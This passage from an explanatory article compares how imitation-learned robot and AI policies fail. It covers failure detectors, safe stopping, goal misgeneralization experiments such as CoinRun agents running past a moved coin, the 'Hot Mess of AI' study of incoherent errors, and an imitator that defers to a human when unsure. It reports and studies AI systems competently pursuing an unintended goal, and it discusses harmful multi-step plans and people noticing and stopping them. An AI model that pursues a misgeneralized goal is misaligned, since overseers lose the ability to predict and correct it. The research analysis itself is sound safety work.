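| Detector | Box: failures detected | Box: false alarms in successful runs | Chair: failures detected | Chair: false alarms in successful runs | Chair: time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
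| Action consistency | 99% | 6% | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Video model | 77% | 9% | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Both (Sentinel) | 100% | 13% | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

In other simulated tests, where the robots mostly stalled or drifted, action consistency alone detected 44% of failures, while both detectors together detected 93%. The chair test included only ten failures and ten successes, and a detector that misses a quarter of all failures would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

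Agia and colleagues measured alarm times from the start of the run, so the times do not show how long the robot had already been failing. *FailureSpot* (2026) trains a detector to identify when a failure begins, and reports more accurate and timely alarms. Other recent work tries to reduce the computation needed for detection. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses a small detector that reads the robot policy's internal activations. *VLA-FAIL* combines an accurate score with one that warns earlier but less reliably, and adds very little computation. The earlier score works especially well for detecting endless retries and default actions.

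Lowering any detector's threshold makes it catch failures sooner but also raises more false alarms. If a policy fails in one run out of 100, and a detector catches every failure but also raises an alarm in 10% of successful runs, only about one alarm in 11 is real. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the machine does after an alarm.

### When stopping is safe

Stopping works well for a slow arm that can hold its position. A person can look at the scene, move the arm and restart the task, so ten false alarms waste only some time. Stopping works less well for an arm holding a pan over a flame, or for a surgical robot in the middle of a cut.

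A fast machine also needs room to stop. If the drifting car brakes at 6 meters per second squared, it needs 75 meters to stop from 30 meters per second. It will cross the line after 103 meters, so it must begin to brake within the first 28 meters, or about 0.9 seconds. A monitor that takes 14 seconds to respond would be useless, because the car would have traveled 420 meters. At 1 meter per second, the car would have drifted only 12 centimeters in those 14 seconds and could stop within another 10 centimeters of travel.

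Even a successful stop can create a new danger. A car that halts in a fast lane becomes an obstacle for other drivers. A walking robot has to put its foot down before it can stand still, and a drone has to hover or land. Stopping these machines therefore takes a controller that works in the unfamiliar states the cloned policy has reached. That controller is less likely to fail at the same moment as the policy if it is separate and does not rely on the same camera images or training data.

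### Losing competence or pursuing the wrong goal

Some AI safety researchers worry more about a system that stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal than about one that loses its competence. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an agent that has lost its abilities can only cause accidents. If imitators become incoherent outside their training data, while systems trained to earn rewards remain capable, then imitators would fail more safely.

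Langosco and colleagues call the competent kind of failure goal misgeneralization. Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the right end.

They found similar behavior in other games:

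- An agent trained to reach cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training. When they were plentiful, it usually collected all of them before it opened the remaining chests, although spare keys were worthless.

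Their formal definition compares two explanations for a run τ. One probability, p_agt(τ), assumes that the policy optimizes some reward, and averages over many possible rewards. The other, p_dev(τ), averages over policies that need not optimize anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the policy earns little of the intended reward in a new environment and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

More varied training reduced the problem, much as recovery data reduces covariate shift. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level.

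These experiments show that competent failure is possible, but all the agents learned by reinforcement learning. They don't show that a clone would have done better. If an expert always runs right to reach the coin, recordings of it fit "go to the coin" and "go right" equally well. A clone trained on them could learn to go right and run past a moved coin just as skillfully.

Cloned driving policies face a similar ambiguity when they rely on the car's recent motion. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) tests for this by keeping one second of past motion the same and changing the destination, so that the car might have to turn or change lanes instead of going straight. A planner that continues smoothly along the old route can still control the car but fails to follow the new route.

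### Consistent and inconsistent errors

More recent evidence concerns how consistently AI models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same questions and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose one robot always puts a cup 3 centimeters to the right of its target, while another puts it 3 centimeters to the left or right with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the error-incoherence is 0 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

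The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. On science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, errors were less consistent when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, even though accuracy was about the same.

The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues call the result for long tasks their most robust finding and describe the effect of model size as inconsistent. They conclude that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

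In one of their behavioral cloning experiments, they trained networks of different sizes on recordings of a simple program that minimizes a mathematical function, to predict the program's next step. When the networks ran on their own predictions, error-incoherence rose with every step. The smaller networks eventually could no longer follow the right path and stalled. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size, so the networks learned where the program was heading before they learned to get there reliably.

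RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence is a ratio and does not show how large or harmful the errors are. A model that is almost always right can score near 1 if its few errors are random. RobertM also argues that the bias of the small cloned networks reflects a lack of ability, so it reveals little about systems with harmful goals. In a reply, the paper's team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency between repeated attempts, and that some of the writing overstated the implications.

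*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so the extra variety could come from the questions rather than the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the score combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

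The choice of models is a larger problem for comparing imitators with goal-pursuers. The leading models in the study first learned to imitate text, then learned to reason through reinforcement learning. If their errors become less consistent on long tasks, training toward a goal does not guarantee that a model stays competent when it fails. The study has no matching group of pure imitators, so it cannot show which kind of system fails more safely.

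### How much protection incoherence offers

Incoherence protects against harms that require a long series of correct actions. If a harmful plan has 50 steps and a system gets each one right 80% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, it completes the plan about once in 70,000 attempts. A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it in 95% of attempts. This protection is the strongest reason to prefer an incoherent failure, especially if people would notice the plan and try to stop it.

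But many accidents require only one wrong action. A heavy car at highway speed can kill someone even if the system driving it has no plan, and random steering makes that more likely. Training toward a well-chosen goal can make such a system safer, as it did for the policy of Gao and colleagues, which lost reward for collisions. Other goals may have the opposite effect. *End2Race* (2025) cites a racing study in which policies trained by reinforcement learning drove faster laps than a cloned policy but collided more often.

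The argument's other weakness is that a capable imitator may stay coherent outside its training data. It may have learned general skills that still work in new situations, but apply them differently than its expert would. The clone that runs past the coin would be one example. If the expert pursues goals, a good enough imitator will also learn to pursue them, as the larger networks began to do when they copied the minimizing program. It may then continue toward a slightly different goal in situations where the expert would have stopped or asked for advice. The argument is therefore more likely to hold for weak imitators than for strong ones.

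### An imitator that defers when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose an imitator that hands control back to the demonstrator (their term for the expert) when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do. It begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. At every step, it does the following:

1. It updates the weights to favor models that predicted the demonstrator's past actions well.
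2. It keeps the leading models. A model stays in this group if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives.
4. It chooses actions with these probabilities, and uses the remaining probability to let the demonstrator choose.

Suppose three leading models give braking a probability of 90%, 80% and 30%, and give the remaining probability to continuing. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, so it brakes 30% of the time, continues 10% of the time, and defers to the driver the other 60%. If all the models gave the same probabilities, it would never defer.

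If the true model of the demonstrator is in the leading group, the probability that the imitator chooses a given action without deferring is at most the demonstrator's probability of taking it. Deferring adds at most the demonstrator's probability again. At any step, the action is therefore at most twice as likely as under the demonstrator, and an action the demonstrator would never take remains impossible.

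Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the leading group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also prove that the imitator defers less and less often. If θ is the probability of deferring at a given step and |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is at most

|A| × (24/w + 12)/α³.

A further theorem shows that if a bad event is sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts, it stays unlikely when the imitator acts. Unlike most theory of imitation learning, these results do not assume that the learner can start again after a failure, so they also apply when a crash would end the learning.

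However, the numerical guarantees are very weak. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true model stays in the leading group with at least 99% probability. But the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 5 × 10¹⁵, which would allow the imitator to defer at every step in any practical run. For a task of 1,000 steps, the limit on bad events is informative only if their probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^(−7,000,000).

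The imitator did much better in a small simulation. It had to recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. With about half a million possible models of the demonstrator, it deferred about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Only about three-eighths of the steps involved a request, so it deferred on roughly 4% of requests.

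The method requires a list of models that includes the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. The developer must choose α well below w without knowing w. The results about events also require an action to have the same effect whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Keeping track of every plausible model would be impractical for a large network. The demonstrator must also always be available to act in time, which is harder in a car that will leave its lane in 3.4 seconds than at a travel agency.

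Deferring could also help with the competent failures in CoinRun. If "go to the coin" and "go right" are both leading models, they predict different actions as soon as the coin appears somewhere new, so the imitator is likely to defer. ThriftyDAgger's novelty test also relies on disagreement, but among only a few trained networks. If all of them have learned to go right, the system will run past the coin without requesting help.
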